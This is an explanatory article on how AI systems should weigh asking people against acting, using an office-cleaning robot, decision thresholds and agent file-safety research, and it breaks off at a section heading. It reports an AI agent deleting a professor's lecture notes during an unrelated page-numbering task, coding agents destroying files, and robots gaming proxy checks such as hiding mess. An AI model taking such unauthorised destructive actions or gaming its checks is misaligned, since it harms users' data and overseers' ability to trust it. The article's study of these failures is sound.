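# Learning from limited human feedback: when an AI system should ask before it throws something away

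## Why an automated cleaner cannot ask about everything

Learning from limited human feedback is the area of machine learning that deals with systems whose work people can judge only in small samples. A person could judge any one decision, but the decisions are too many, or come too fast, for anyone to judge them all, so the system has to infer most of the answers from the few that people give. The problem is most serious when a wrong decision destroys something people can rarely get back. A robot that clears an office, or a program that clears a disk or an inbox, has to tell rubbish from things people want.

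*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) posed the problem in the form used here. The paper describes five research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed machine learning systems, and illustrates all five with a fictional robot that cleans an office. In the problem called scalable oversight, the robot should throw out stray objects that are unlikely to belong to anyone, such as candy wrappers, and put aside those that might, such as phones. It can check its judgement by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it may have to limit how often it asks, so it needs a way to handle the remaining objects correctly without asking.

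"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classifies accidents by where the design goes wrong. Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision. Sometimes the objective is right but the system learns badly, from poor data or through dangerous experiments. With stray objects, the designer has a sound way to evaluate the robot's work, which is to ask a person, but asking often is impractical. The harm then comes from "bad extrapolations from limited samples".

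Amodei and colleagues would ideally judge a cleaning robot by how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. Nobody will do that every evening, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot can do well on both checks even if it has just thrown away somebody's phone.

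Suppose that 20 people share an office, the robot finds 400 stray items in it, and a person needs half a minute to look at an item and answer a question about it. If the robot knows whom to ask, one question per item takes 200 minutes of people's time. If it doesn't, and asks all 20 people about every item, they face 8,000 questions and spend about 67 working hours in total answering them. The *oversight cost* is the time, attention and patience that people spend answering questions and checking the system's work.

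A *query* is a question the system asks a person to learn how to treat an item or a kind of item. The answer supplies a *label*, such as "wanted" or "not wanted", which the system attaches to the example and learns from. An item is wanted if someone would mind losing it. Suppose 40 of the 400 items are wanted. A robot that bins everything without asking makes 40 *false discards*, each the loss of a wanted item. A robot that bins nothing makes 360 *false keeps*, each an unwanted item left in the office.

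The robot's *prior* is what it believes before it has asked anything. If it knows only that an item is stray, a sensible prior in this office is a 10% chance that someone wants it. Looking at the item changes that probability, perhaps to well under 1% for a candy wrapper and close to 100% for a phone, so it isn't worth asking whether anyone wants either of them. The doubtful cases are items like the loose cable, the half-used notebook and the jar with something growing in it. How many of these are worth asking about depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

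### Learning when most rewards are hidden

The main remedy Amodei and colleagues propose is *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward may come after each step or after each episode, a complete run such as one evening's cleaning. In the semi-supervised version, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes but is judged on the rewards from all of them. A robot that cleans carefully only on the evening when somebody inspects the office has done badly, even if every reward it saw was high.

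The agent may see rewards chosen at random, or it may request the ones that would help it most. The same choice exists throughout machine learning, between *passive learning*, where the system takes whatever labelled examples it gets, and *active learning*, where it chooses which examples a person will label. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an entry on a reference site that covers AI alignment, explains that human effort goes further on the cases most likely to be informative than on every case or a random subset. If the system can ask about only 20 of the 400 items, a random draw would include two wanted items on average and many wrappers. An active learner would try to use all 20 queries on cables and notebooks.

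The unlabelled episodes are also useful. Amodei and colleagues expect learning to be very slow if an agent ignores them and applies an ordinary algorithm to the labelled ones. They would rather have the agent train a model to predict the reward from what it observes, then use the predictions where the real reward is missing, with some allowance for their uncertainty. Or the agent could pick out striking events and ask about those. It can also learn how its surroundings behave from unlabelled episodes, since that requires no reward.

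The robot needs to find quicker substitutes for the full evaluation and learn when to trust them. It might discover that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" usually agrees with a detailed inspection, and later that a check for visible dirt agrees nearly as well. Amodei and colleagues see a safety benefit in this approach. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's reaction no longer tracks the real reward, so a robot that relies on that reaction to estimate the reward has a reason not to hide messes. The argument works only if the occasional full inspection would find the mess. Wrongly discarded objects are harder to detect, because the object is gone and its owner may think they lost it somewhere else.

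The 2016 paper proposed this as a research programme and suggested two first experiments. The first would test whether an agent that saw its reward on only a random 10% of episodes could learn simple control tasks nearly as fast as one that saw it on every episode. The second would test whether an agent could learn an Atari game by asking how many points it got on a handful of well-chosen frames.

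Later work put a price on each look. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) the agent chooses at every step both an action and whether to observe the resulting reward, and pays a fixed query cost, *c*, whenever it observes. It tries to maximise

total reward − *c* × number of queries.

This changes the purpose of asking. Active learning usually aims for an accurate model, but here the agent aims to act well, so a question incurs *c* without any benefit if the answer would not change what the agent does. For example, a cleaner that already knows people care little about wrappers has no reason to find out exactly how little.

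The agent in that model can ask only about its current action. In the 2016 paper, the check comes after the robot has cleaned, when people say whether they have lost anything. A cleaner that asks before discarding an item can save it, but asking afterwards can only improve how it treats similar items in future, unless the discarded item can still be retrieved from the bin.

The robot also cannot treat silence as approval. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) separates the source of feedback, called the monitor, from the task. If a human supervisor leaves the room, the agent stops seeing rewards, but the task is the same, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. A related paper, *Beyond Optimism* (2024), describes an agent that can press a button to reveal its rewards but is penalised while they are visible. Once the agent knows the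 task, its best behaviour is to leave the button alone and go straight to the goal, but it has to press the button first to learn this. Queries in an office work in much the same way, because the robot accepts the burden of asking early so that it can stop asking later.

An agent can never observe the results of some actions, whatever it does. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* gives an example in which one direction leads to gold bars and another leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never observe which, so under the paper's approach it assumes the worst case and takes the gold. A robot faces much the same problem when it throws out a scarf in May that its owner doesn't miss until November. No complaint will reach the robot in time to teach it anything, so it has some reason to assume the worst about discards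 of that kind.

Amodei and colleagues also consider having an agent check risky actions with a person before taking them. They note that the agent must judge well which actions are risky and needs something safe to do while it waits. A cleaner can usually wait safely by leaving the item where it is or *setting it aside*, which means moving it to a place where people can recover it for a fixed time before it is thrown away. Judging the risk is much harder, since a robot that confidently mistakes a keepsake for rubbish will not ask about it.

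### Owned, wanted and authorised

The rule for the 2016 robot refers to things "unlikely to belong to anyone". Taken literally, that is the wrong test. The candy wrapper belonged to whoever bought the candy, and the robot may bin it because nobody wants it. Three questions are easy to confuse here: who owns the item, whether anyone wants it, and who has the authority to dispose of it. The confusion goes unnoticed because in ordinary life one person often answers all three. Four objects from the office show that answering one question doesn't always settle the others.

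| Item | Who owns it? | Does anyone want it? | Who can authorise its disposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mug that one colleague lent another | The lender | Yes, probably both of them | The lender |
| An umbrella in the stand since spring | Unknown, perhaps nobody any longer | Unclear | The owner, or whoever runs lost property under the office's rules |
| A crumpled draft on its author's desk | The author | No | The author |
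| A stapler that the whole room uses | The employer | Yes, several people | Whoever manages the equipment |

Suppose the robot finds the mug on the borrower's desk and asks "is this yours?" The borrower truthfully answers no. If the robot then records the mug as having no owner, it will throw away the lender's mug. Even the answer "I've finished with it" would not justify throwing the mug away, because the borrower has no right to give it away or destroy it.

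Whether the umbrella is abandoned depends on what its owner intends, and an umbrella that someone has given up looks exactly like one that someone forgot and would be glad to have back. Authority is easier to establish. If the office has a rule that the manager may clear the stand after 60 days, the robot can act on the manager's instruction without learning whose umbrella it was. It may still commit a false discard, because the owner may mind the loss even if the discard was permitted.

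The crumpled draft is the reverse case. Its owner is known, is a few steps away, and would be glad to see it gone. A robot that kept everything with an identifiable owner would keep much of the office's rubbish. It still needs permission to take the draft, but that permission can be given in advance. Many people tell a cleaner once that anything in the wastepaper basket can go, and never discuss it again. That permission may not cover what is on top of the desk.

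The robot could ask all 20 people whether the stapler is theirs, and all 20 could truthfully say no. One person could tell it to throw the stapler away because it jams, but that person doesn't speak for the employer or the other 19 people.

So a label has to record which question the person answered. "Not mine" is evidence about ownership, but only weak evidence about whether the item is wanted. False discards and unauthorised actions also need separate records, because either can happen without the other. Throwing away the umbrella may be a false discard even with the manager's permission, while taking a worthless draft out of a locked drawer is not a false discard but is still something the robot should not do.

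### A law professor's lecture notes

Software agents that can open, edit and delete files now face the same decisions. In early November 2026, William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's AI system Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, then went to lunch. PC Format's *Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reproduces his post about what followed: "Claude deleted a year of con law lecture notes and my current syllabus."

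The lost files were the final syllabus for the autumn 2026 term and the class notes from 2023. According to Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), the agent had found a single wrong reference, involving pages 484 and 485, and had not made the edits Baude wanted. It told him about the deletion before he noticed it. According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), its message also said the files might be recoverable through Dropbox, the file-storage service, and asked whether he would restore them or whether it should try. Baude recovered everything through Dropbox but still told the story publicly, in what Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* describes as a public service announcement.

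There was no doubt about who owned the files, and little reason to doubt that Baude wanted them, since one was the syllabus for a course then under way and had "FINAL" in its name. But the agent had no authority to delete them. A request to correct page numbers gives permission to change some numbers inside some documents, not to delete the documents or to touch a syllabus at all. If the agent saw any reason to delete the files, it could have settled the matter by asking Baude. He was away from his desk, so the answer might have taken an hour, but the agent could have left the files in place while it waited.

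A rule about asking first assumes the agent knew it was about to delete something. If it judged the files to be redundant, the rule would have protected them. But if it ran a faulty command and discovered the result afterwards, it would not have thought to ask, and only a recoverable copy, which Dropbox supplied, could help. A single incident can't show how often agents delete things their users want, which takes controlled tests, but it does show that an agent can delete files during a task that has little to do with deletion.

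## Deciding whether to discard, keep, set aside or ask

Suppose the cleaning robot has permission to clear the office and is unsure only about which items people want. It can discard an item, keep it or ask about it. The best choice depends on how likely it is that someone wants the item, and on how much harm or inconvenience would come from discarding a wanted item, keeping an unwanted one or asking.

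Call the probability that someone wants the item *p*, the loss from a false discard *L*, the cost of a false keep *K* and the cost of a query *c*. A robot that discards the item loses *L* with probability *p*, so discarding has an expected cost of *pL*. Keeping it costs *K* if nobody wants it, which makes (1 − *p*)*K* on average. Asking costs *c* whichever way the answer goes, because the robot then does the right thing. (This assumes a correct answer. People sometimes give wrong ones, and then asking costs more than *c*.)

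If the robot can't ask, it should discard when *pL* is less than (1 − *p*)*K*, which means when

*p* < *K* / (*K* + *L*).

If it can ask, a query is cheaper than discarding when *p* is above *c*/*L*, and cheaper than keeping when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*K*. So the robot should ask when

*c*/*L* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*K*.

No value of *p* satisfies this unless *c* is below *KL*/(*K* + *L*), the most an answer can be worth. The *value of information* is the expected reduction in loss from deciding after an answer instead of before it. Here it equals the smaller of *pL* and (1 − *p*)*K*, because the robot expects to lose that much by making its best guess. It is largest when the two guesses are equally bad, at *p* = *K*/(*K* + *L*).

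Suppose we measure losses in units of the half minute that one person needs to answer a question, so *c* = 1. Let a false keep be a loss of 2 units (one minute) and a false discard a loss of 100 (50 minutes). The robot should then discard an item if the chance that someone wants it is below 1%, ask if it is between 1% and 50%, and keep the item if it is higher. So a robot that is 90% sure a cable is rubbish should still ask about it. Asking is most valuable at about 2%, where discarding and keeping have the same expected loss. An item at 50% is more uncertain, but keeping it loses only 1 unit on average, the same as asking.

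With these numbers, no answer is worth more than 1.96 units. If the robot doesn't know whose cable it is and asks all 20 people, it spends 20 units, about ten times the most it could save. Whether asking is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on whether the robot knows whom to ask.

### Four hundred stray items

In this version of the office example, 20 of the 400 stray items are wanted instead of 40, and the robot sorts all 400 into three groups by appearance. If the robot's probabilities are right, the groups contain 0.5, 5.5 and 14 wanted items on average. The last three columns of the table give the expected cost per item of each choice.

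| Group | Items | Chance that someone wants each | Discard | Keep | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrappers and similar | 250 | 0.2% | 0.20 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Loose cables, old pens | 100 | 5.5% | 5.50 | 1.89 | 1 |
| Half-used notebooks | 50 | 28% | 28.00 | 1.44 | 1 |

Binning everything results in a total loss of 2,000 units, compared with 760 for keeping everything and 400 for asking about every item. Without asking, the robot does best by binning the wrappers and keeping the rest, for a loss of 311. Under the rule, it still bins the wrappers but asks about the other 150 items, and the loss falls to 200. The questions take 75 minutes of people's time.

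Asking lets the robot clear clutter that the best silent policy would leave behind, but it doesn't save any more wanted items. A robot that can't ask keeps all the cables and notebooks, so their owners lose nothing, but about 130 pieces of clutter stay in the office. Both policies lose half a wanted item on average, all from the wrappers, which the robot discards without asking. If the wrappers' chances of being wanted are independent, there is a 39% chance of losing at least one wanted item among the 250. Asking about every wrapper would remove that risk, but the 250 extra questions would count as 250 units of loss and prevent an expected loss of 50.

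### Earlier versions of the rule

Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes a similar rule from pattern recognition. It sets out the best way for a system to decline to classify an input, and relates the error rate to the refusal rate. Machine-learning researchers call the ability to decline a *reject option*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states Chow's rule for two classes. If a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of *c*, the classifier should decline when the probability of a class lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. The office rule gives the same result when *L* and *K* are both 1.

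Charoenphakdee and colleagues also noticed that the classifier can follow the rule without estimating the exact probability. If *c* is 0.2, it makes the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96, because both are above the threshold of 0.8. They therefore train classifiers that only have to determine which side of a threshold an input is on. A cleaner built this way would have one classifier for the 1% threshold and another for the 50% threshold, and would ask about items that fall between the two thresholds.

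A 1% threshold is still hard to apply correctly. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only for a system with exact probabilities, which no real system has. If a robot estimates a 0.5% chance that the owner wants a keepsake, when the true chance is 20%, it will throw the keepsake away without asking, however carefully someone chose the error costs.

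A low probability can also come from ignorance. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a system to decline to make a prediction. In ambiguity rejection, the system has seen many similar cases with different outcomes. For example, some people want to keep their half-used notebooks and others don't, and the robot can't tell which from the cover. In novelty rejection, the input is unlike anything in the training data. A robot trained on wrappers and cables might meet a hand-carved chess piece and confidently classify it as packaging. Because the computed probability may not reveal this, a designer can add a separate filter that compares each item with the training examples and holds back the unusual ones. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any classifier, but often makes worse rejection decisions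 overall because it can't learn from the classifier's mistakes.

Doctors face a similar choice when deciding whether to test a patient before treating, except that the test itself can do harm. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat; above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing; and between them, the doctor should test. Both thresholds depend partly on the test's reliability and risks.

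Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied the same reasoning to software that offers help. His program LookOut read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in between, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment when it was high. It learned to make these estimates from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

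A question disrupts users more when they are concentrating on something else, so Horvitz made the thresholds depend on the user's attention. He measured how long people spent reading a message before they opened the calendar, found that they took longer over longer messages, and had LookOut delay its offers accordingly. A cleaner could likewise hold its questions about a notebook until the notebook's owner is doing something that needs little attention, such as putting on a coat.

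LookOut also showed the user the whole week when it could not work out the day of a meeting. When a system is uncertain, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly, because the user then has less to undo. For a cleaner, doing less can mean moving an item instead of destroying it.

### The value of a shelf by the door

The robot could also set items aside on a shelf. Suppose carrying and storing each item adds a loss of 0.2 units, and owners reclaim 90% of the wanted items before the robot empties the shelf. The expected loss from setting an item aside is then 0.2 plus a tenth of the expected loss from discarding it, or 0.2 + 10*p*. This is the lowest expected loss of any option when *p* is between about 0.22% and 8%.

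The robot still throws away the wrappers, at 0.2%, though only just. It still asks about each notebook. It puts the cables and pens on the shelf, at 0.75 units each, compared with 1 for asking. The total falls from 200 units to 175, and the robot asks 50 questions instead of 150.

The total is lower, but the robot now loses 1.05 wanted items on average instead of 0.5, because owners fail to reclaim one in ten of the wanted cables and pens. In exchange, people spend 50 fewer minutes answering questions. Whether this is a good trade depends on *L* and on the 90% reclaim rate. If owners reclaim less than about 85% of what they want, asking about the cables gives a lower total than shelving them.

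Environmental economists worked out why a choice that can be reversed has extra value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, traces the idea to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. Its example is a forest that a government can preserve or permanently convert to farmland, when nobody yet knows what the forest is worth. If the government waits to find out, converting the forest yields 140 in either case, while preserving it yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it proves less valuable. Waiting lets the government preserve the forest in the first case and convert it in the second, a choice it no longer has once it cuts the trees down.

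Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes the general case. Someone who waits gets the expected value of the best choice, E[max], which is never smaller than max[E], the best expected value available to someone who commits now. Fisher showed that the difference is what investment economists call the value of an option to postpone. For a cable in the office, the best immediate choice is to keep it, with a loss of 1.89 units. Shelving it reduces the loss to 0.75, so the chance to wait for an owner is worth 1.14 units after accounting for the use of the shelf.

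The value of waiting is less clear outside worked examples, and the OECD found few estimates of it. A 2002 study of Costa Rican forests concluded that this extra value justified preserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly. The same may well be true of a cleaner, since an error in *p* or *L* can outweigh the benefit of a shelf.

As the OECD chapter states, waiting helps only if it can bring information. An owner on parental leave won't come to the shelf within a week, and neither will the owner of a scarf left behind in May. The reclaim rate for such items is close to zero, so setting them aside only delays discarding them. The robot should find the owner or keep the item instead.

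Other items lose their value or cause harm while they are set aside. A sandwich left on a shelf soon spoils and smells. Anyone passing can read medical letters left in an open box by the door, and a company that moves a customer's file to a recycle folder has not erased it as the customer asked. Storage also runs out. Moving unwanted files to another folder on a full disk frees no space, and items are hard to find on a shelf that is always full.

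### File systems that let an agent change its mind

Software agents can set things aside much better than an office can, because a computer can hold back a deletion without moving anything, but few agents have had a way to do this. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Where they could tell whether the user recovered, the harm was at least partly unrecoverable in 40% of cases and took substantial effort to repair in another 29%. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a deletion they reversed in a minute, so these figures don't show how often ordinary accidents are this hard to repair.

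The reports include failures that no rule about asking would have caught. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", failed to account for the command line reading that symbol as the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory. The agent may have been right that nobody wanted the file, and the user would have said yes if asked for permission to delete it.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that makes such mistakes reversible. When an agent changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original in place. At the end, the user reviews the list of changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them, and the agent cannot commit them itself. YoloFS also records a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed, so it can go back a step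 if the result looks wrong.

YoloFS was tested on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Anthropic's Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, it saw the changes and accepted them as normal. In one of these, a script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be part of deploying the program. The user could still have rejected those changes, but the experiment did not test whether a real user would notice them in a long list.

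YoloFS asks in advance only about access to files the user hasn't yet cleared, because reading a password can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, it interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with nearly identical success rates. The count leaves out the review at the end, so some of the work of oversight has only moved there. Other agents have simpler versions of the same protection. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, which logs file changes so they can be reversed and lets the user choose how much it may do without approval.

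A system like YoloFS would have shown the deletion of William Baude's lecture notes in its list of changes before applying it to the real files.

### Training a model to execute, ask or refuse

An office robot with three groups of items can apply the rule using a table of probabilities, but an agent that sends emails, edits records and manages passwords has far too many kinds of action for a table. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, used examples to train a small language model to make the choice. The model reads each action an agent proposes, along with the user's request, earlier steps and any notes about the user's preferences, and decides whether the agent should execute the action, ask the user or refuse.

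The cost rule does not include refusing as an option. Under the training labels, the system should refuse only actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants, such as leaking data or destroying audit records. It should ask when the user's intention or authority is unclear, when the target is ambiguous (for example, two files have the same name), or when a single action is irreversible and has a large effect.

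Chen and colleagues assembled 9,203 labelled actions, about half of them from agents working in real office software and the rest from existing tests. Two language models labelled each action and the researchers settled the disagreements. The trained model gives a probability to each of the three decisions. If refusing is the most probable, it refuses. Otherwise it computes

*q* = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

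and executes if *q* is at least a threshold, τ, which the operator sets. Raising τ makes the model ask more often, and nobody has to retrain it.

On 1,436 test actions, the model chose the labelled decision 91.0% of the time. It asked about 5.05% of the actions it should have executed, and executed 4.96% of those it should have asked about. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.7%. DeepSeek-V3 asked needlessly only 3.7% of the time, but it executed 58% of the actions it should have asked about.

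The comparison somewhat favors the trained model, because it had learned from thousands of examples labelled under the same guidelines as the test, while the others had only a prompt. On an email service left out of its training, its accuracy was 85.4%, and its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank from 18 points to under 5. Its rate of needless questions rose to 16.5%. Needless questions are the less harmful error for a cleaner in a new place, but the rate at which the model acted without asking a necessary question also rose, to 7.7%.

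Chen and colleagues tested pairs of identical actions in which a note about the user, such as one saying that the user had already approved this kind of routine change, changed which decision was correct. The trained model scored 88.4% without the notes and 87.0% with them, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. In a separate test with contradictory or out-of-date notes, the trained model's accuracy dropped from 87% to 81%.

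The threshold τ does the same job as the 1% line in the office, but the office rule uses the probability that someone wants the item, while the guard's *q* reflects how likely the labellers were to choose "execute" over "ask". Their guidelines already combine the chance of harm with its size, so an operator can't calculate τ from *L*, *K* and *c*. The researchers chose it by minimising the sum of two error rates, one for needless questions and one for missed ones. This gave 0.68 overall, 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system. They picked 0.68 using the test results, but a value of 0.65 chosen on separate data performed almost identically. The sum gives a percentage point of either error the same weight, so an operator should set τ higher where a missed question can be a hundred times as bad as a needless one.

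### When nobody knows what a loss costs

The obvious objection to this arithmetic is that *L* is a guess. Nobody can say what a stranger's notebook is worth, and the example uses 100 only for convenience.

A rough guess of *L* is often enough. Without the shelf, the robot following the rule bins the wrappers and asks about everything else for any *L* between about 18 and 500. A designer who is unsure whether losing an item wastes ten minutes or four hours can therefore use the same policy. With the shelf, the choice of policy depends more on *L*, as the expected total cost of three policies shows.

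| Policy | Wanted items lost on average | *L* = 50 | *L* = 100 | *L* = 200 | *L* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin wrappers, ask about the other 150 items | 0.5 | 175 | 200 | 250 | 400 |
| Bin wrappers, shelve cables and pens, ask about notebooks | 1.05 | 123 | 175 | 280 | 595 |
| Shelve wrappers, ask about the other 150 items | 0.05 | 203 | 205 | 210 | 225 |

Shelving the cables is the best of the three policies if *L* is 100 and the worst if it is 200. Shelving the wrappers, which in practice means keeping the rubbish bags for a week, is 30 units worse than shelving the cables when *L* is 100, but hardly gets worse as *L* rises. A designer with little idea of *L* has good reason to shelve the wrappers, as long as people will search a week-old bag for something they miss, though the 90% reclaim rate looks optimistic for rubbish bags.

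Horvitz let LookOut's users set the two thresholds directly instead of naming figures, and observed that any such choice still implies a set of values. If the burden of a question counts as 1 unit, someone who tells the robot not to ask about anything below 1% has set *L* to 100. Someone who says no loss is acceptable has to answer questions even about wrappers, because the chance that somebody wants one is never zero. A designer can also limit the number of questions and let the system find the policy with the lowest loss within that limit. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method that does this for classifiers, though someone must still specify how serious each kind of mistake is relative to the other.

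A single *L* can hide large differences between items. An average of 100 could come from 99 wanted items worth 20 each and one worth about 8,000. If the robot can't tell them apart, it should use the average, though it will occasionally destroy the valuable item. If it can recognise even a few signs that an item is irreplaceable, such as handwriting or a photograph, it should give that item a much higher *L* and ask about it at probabilities where it would throw away a pen.

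Interruptions and mistakes can also affect different people. LookOut had one user, who put up with both. In a shared office, the person who answers the question spends the half minute, but the notebook's owner loses it if the system wrongly throws it away. A manager who sets the thresholds to keep interruptions down is partly deciding how much risk to take with other people's things.

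## Finding out who owns an object

Asking about a loose cable costs 1 unit if the robot goes straight to the cable's owner and 20 if it asks everyone in the office. The robot therefore needs some idea of who owns things before it can ask about them cheaply. A rough idea will do. Suppose it gives Ana a 60% chance of owning the cable, Ben 25% and Chloe 15%, and asks them in that order until one of them claims it and says whether to keep it. On average it asks

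0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.55 questions.

Keeping the cable without asking loses 1.89 units, so these questions are worth asking. Keeping a half-used notebook loses only 1.44 units, so if the robot can't guess the owner any better than this, it should leave the notebook where it is.

The owner's name also lets the robot apply whatever it already knows about what that person throws away.

### How people tell

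Blake, Ganea and Harris (2012) point out that no visible feature of an object reliably connects it with one owner. Physical possession is a plausible but often misleading clue, because people lend things, pick up each other's pens and leave their own on other desks. *Exploring the first possessor bias in children* describes the links between people and property as invisible and notes how often ownership changes, yet people keep track of it with hardly any effort.

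People work out who owns an object partly by remembering its history. Friedman and Neary (2008), in *Determining who owns what*, investigated a "first possession" heuristic, under which the first person known to have had an object is its owner, even if other people have it later. People also rely on what others say. According to the summary of earlier research in *Who Is the Rightful Owner?*, two-year-olds attribute a toy to whoever claims it, and three-year-olds can reason that a toy belongs to the person who lets others play with it. People also use stereotypes. For example, they are more likely to assign car keys to an adult than to a child, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Property Values*.

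Robots can use all of these clues, but the clues can lead them to the wrong owner. A robot that relies on possession will assign a borrowed mug to the borrower, and one that relies on first possession will assign a present to the person who gave it.

### A robot that learns from being stopped

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) presents a system that learns who owns what and what it may not do with owned objects. It stores ownership as a graph that links every object to every person with a probability. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because two people may own it together. The system also keeps general rules, which the researchers call norms, and permissions for particular objects. For example, it might be allowed to handle everything of Blake's except a favourite pencil.

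Norms are rules about what the robot must not do, and it may do anything else. The important one for a cleaning robot is `forbid trash if ownedBy any`. Suppose the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person it knows about. The norm against throwing the wallet away then has a strength of 0.75. The robot throws the wallet away if that strength is below a threshold the user has chosen.

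A threshold of 0.8 would be far too lenient for a cleaner. With the costs used for the office, a robot that can't ask should keep anything with more than about a 2% chance of being wanted. The norm also doesn't help with an empty soda can, which Tan and colleagues use as an example of something a robot should discard. Like the candy wrapper, the can belongs to whoever bought it, so a robot that applied the norm literally would keep it unless it treated the can as having no owner.

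A single remark can teach the robot several things. If it reaches for a mug and someone says "Don't, that's Casey's!", the speaker has named an owner, forbidden an action on this mug and hinted at a general rule. Tan and colleagues designed the system to learn from any of these, alone or together.

To learn rules from examples, the system starts with a blanket prohibition and adds conditions, such as the object's colour, location or owner, until the rule covers the forbidden example and as few permitted ones as possible. If someone later permits an action that a rule forbids, the system narrows the rule. It can also accept a rule directly, assuming the speaker may have left out a condition. "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "not while I'm using it", so the system narrows the rule if it conflicts with earlier examples, but doesn't widen it to cover everybody's things.

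For objects that nobody has claimed, the system estimates an owner from the object's position, its colour and how recently each person touched it, using the claimed objects as examples. This estimate serves as the prior when somebody stops the robot. Bayes' rule then gives

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden).

Suppose the robot gives an object a 30% chance of having an owner, and a person says "don't bin that". If ownership were the only possible reason for this, the robot could conclude that the object was certainly owned. But the object might be a battery, which has to go to recycling. Let the chance of some such other reason be 20%, independent of ownership. Before the person spoke, the chance of a prohibition was

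1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.44.

The norm always forbids binning an owned object, so P(forbidden | owned) is 1, and the probability of ownership rises from 0.3 to 0.3 / 0.44, or about 0.68. If the robot then learns that the object is a battery, that fully explains the prohibition, and the probability falls back to 0.3. If the robot instead rules out every reason other than ownership, the probability rises to 1.

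This calculation doesn't help the robot work out which person is the owner, because under a norm about objects owned by *anyone*, the prohibition multiplies every candidate's probability of being the owner by the same factor, here about 2.3. A three-year-old would suspect that the person who spoke is the owner, but the formula has no term for the speaker.

An unexpected prohibition might also mean that the robot has the wrong rules. Tan and colleagues had no principled way to weigh the two explanations, so they used a rule of thumb. If more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with the current rules, the robot looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about ownership.

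The simulated test used 20 coloured blocks and three people, each of whom owned five blocks. The last five had no owner. The system had to learn three norms: not to bin owned blocks, not to pick up one particular person's blocks and not to collect red ones. When it knew the owners and received the correct permissions for every block, its rules predicted 99.5% of permissions correctly. This fell to 94.5% with permissions for half the blocks and 78.7% with a quarter, compared with 58.3% for a system that assumed everything was allowed. With so few examples, the learned rules often differed in meaning from the true ones even where their predictions were right.

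In the test closest to cleaning, the robot had to throw away every block except those the norms protected. It made 6.32 mistakes on average, while a robot that assumed everything was allowed would have made 15. But an instructor corrected every mistake and named the true owner, so somebody had to watch all 20 decisions. In an office without an instructor watching, each attempt to bin an owned object would have been a false discard.

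Tan and colleagues also ran the system on a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. When it picked up a red object to throw away, a user said "No Baxter, that's mine!", and the robot then also left the user's other red objects alone. A second person told it to bin one of those objects. The robot refused and apologised, but when the second person claimed to be the object's only owner and repeated the order, it threw the object away. The robot accepted this claim even though the second person stood to benefit from it and someone else had already claimed the object. Setting the object aside until the first user could reply would have been safer.

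### Asking about the objects that tell it most

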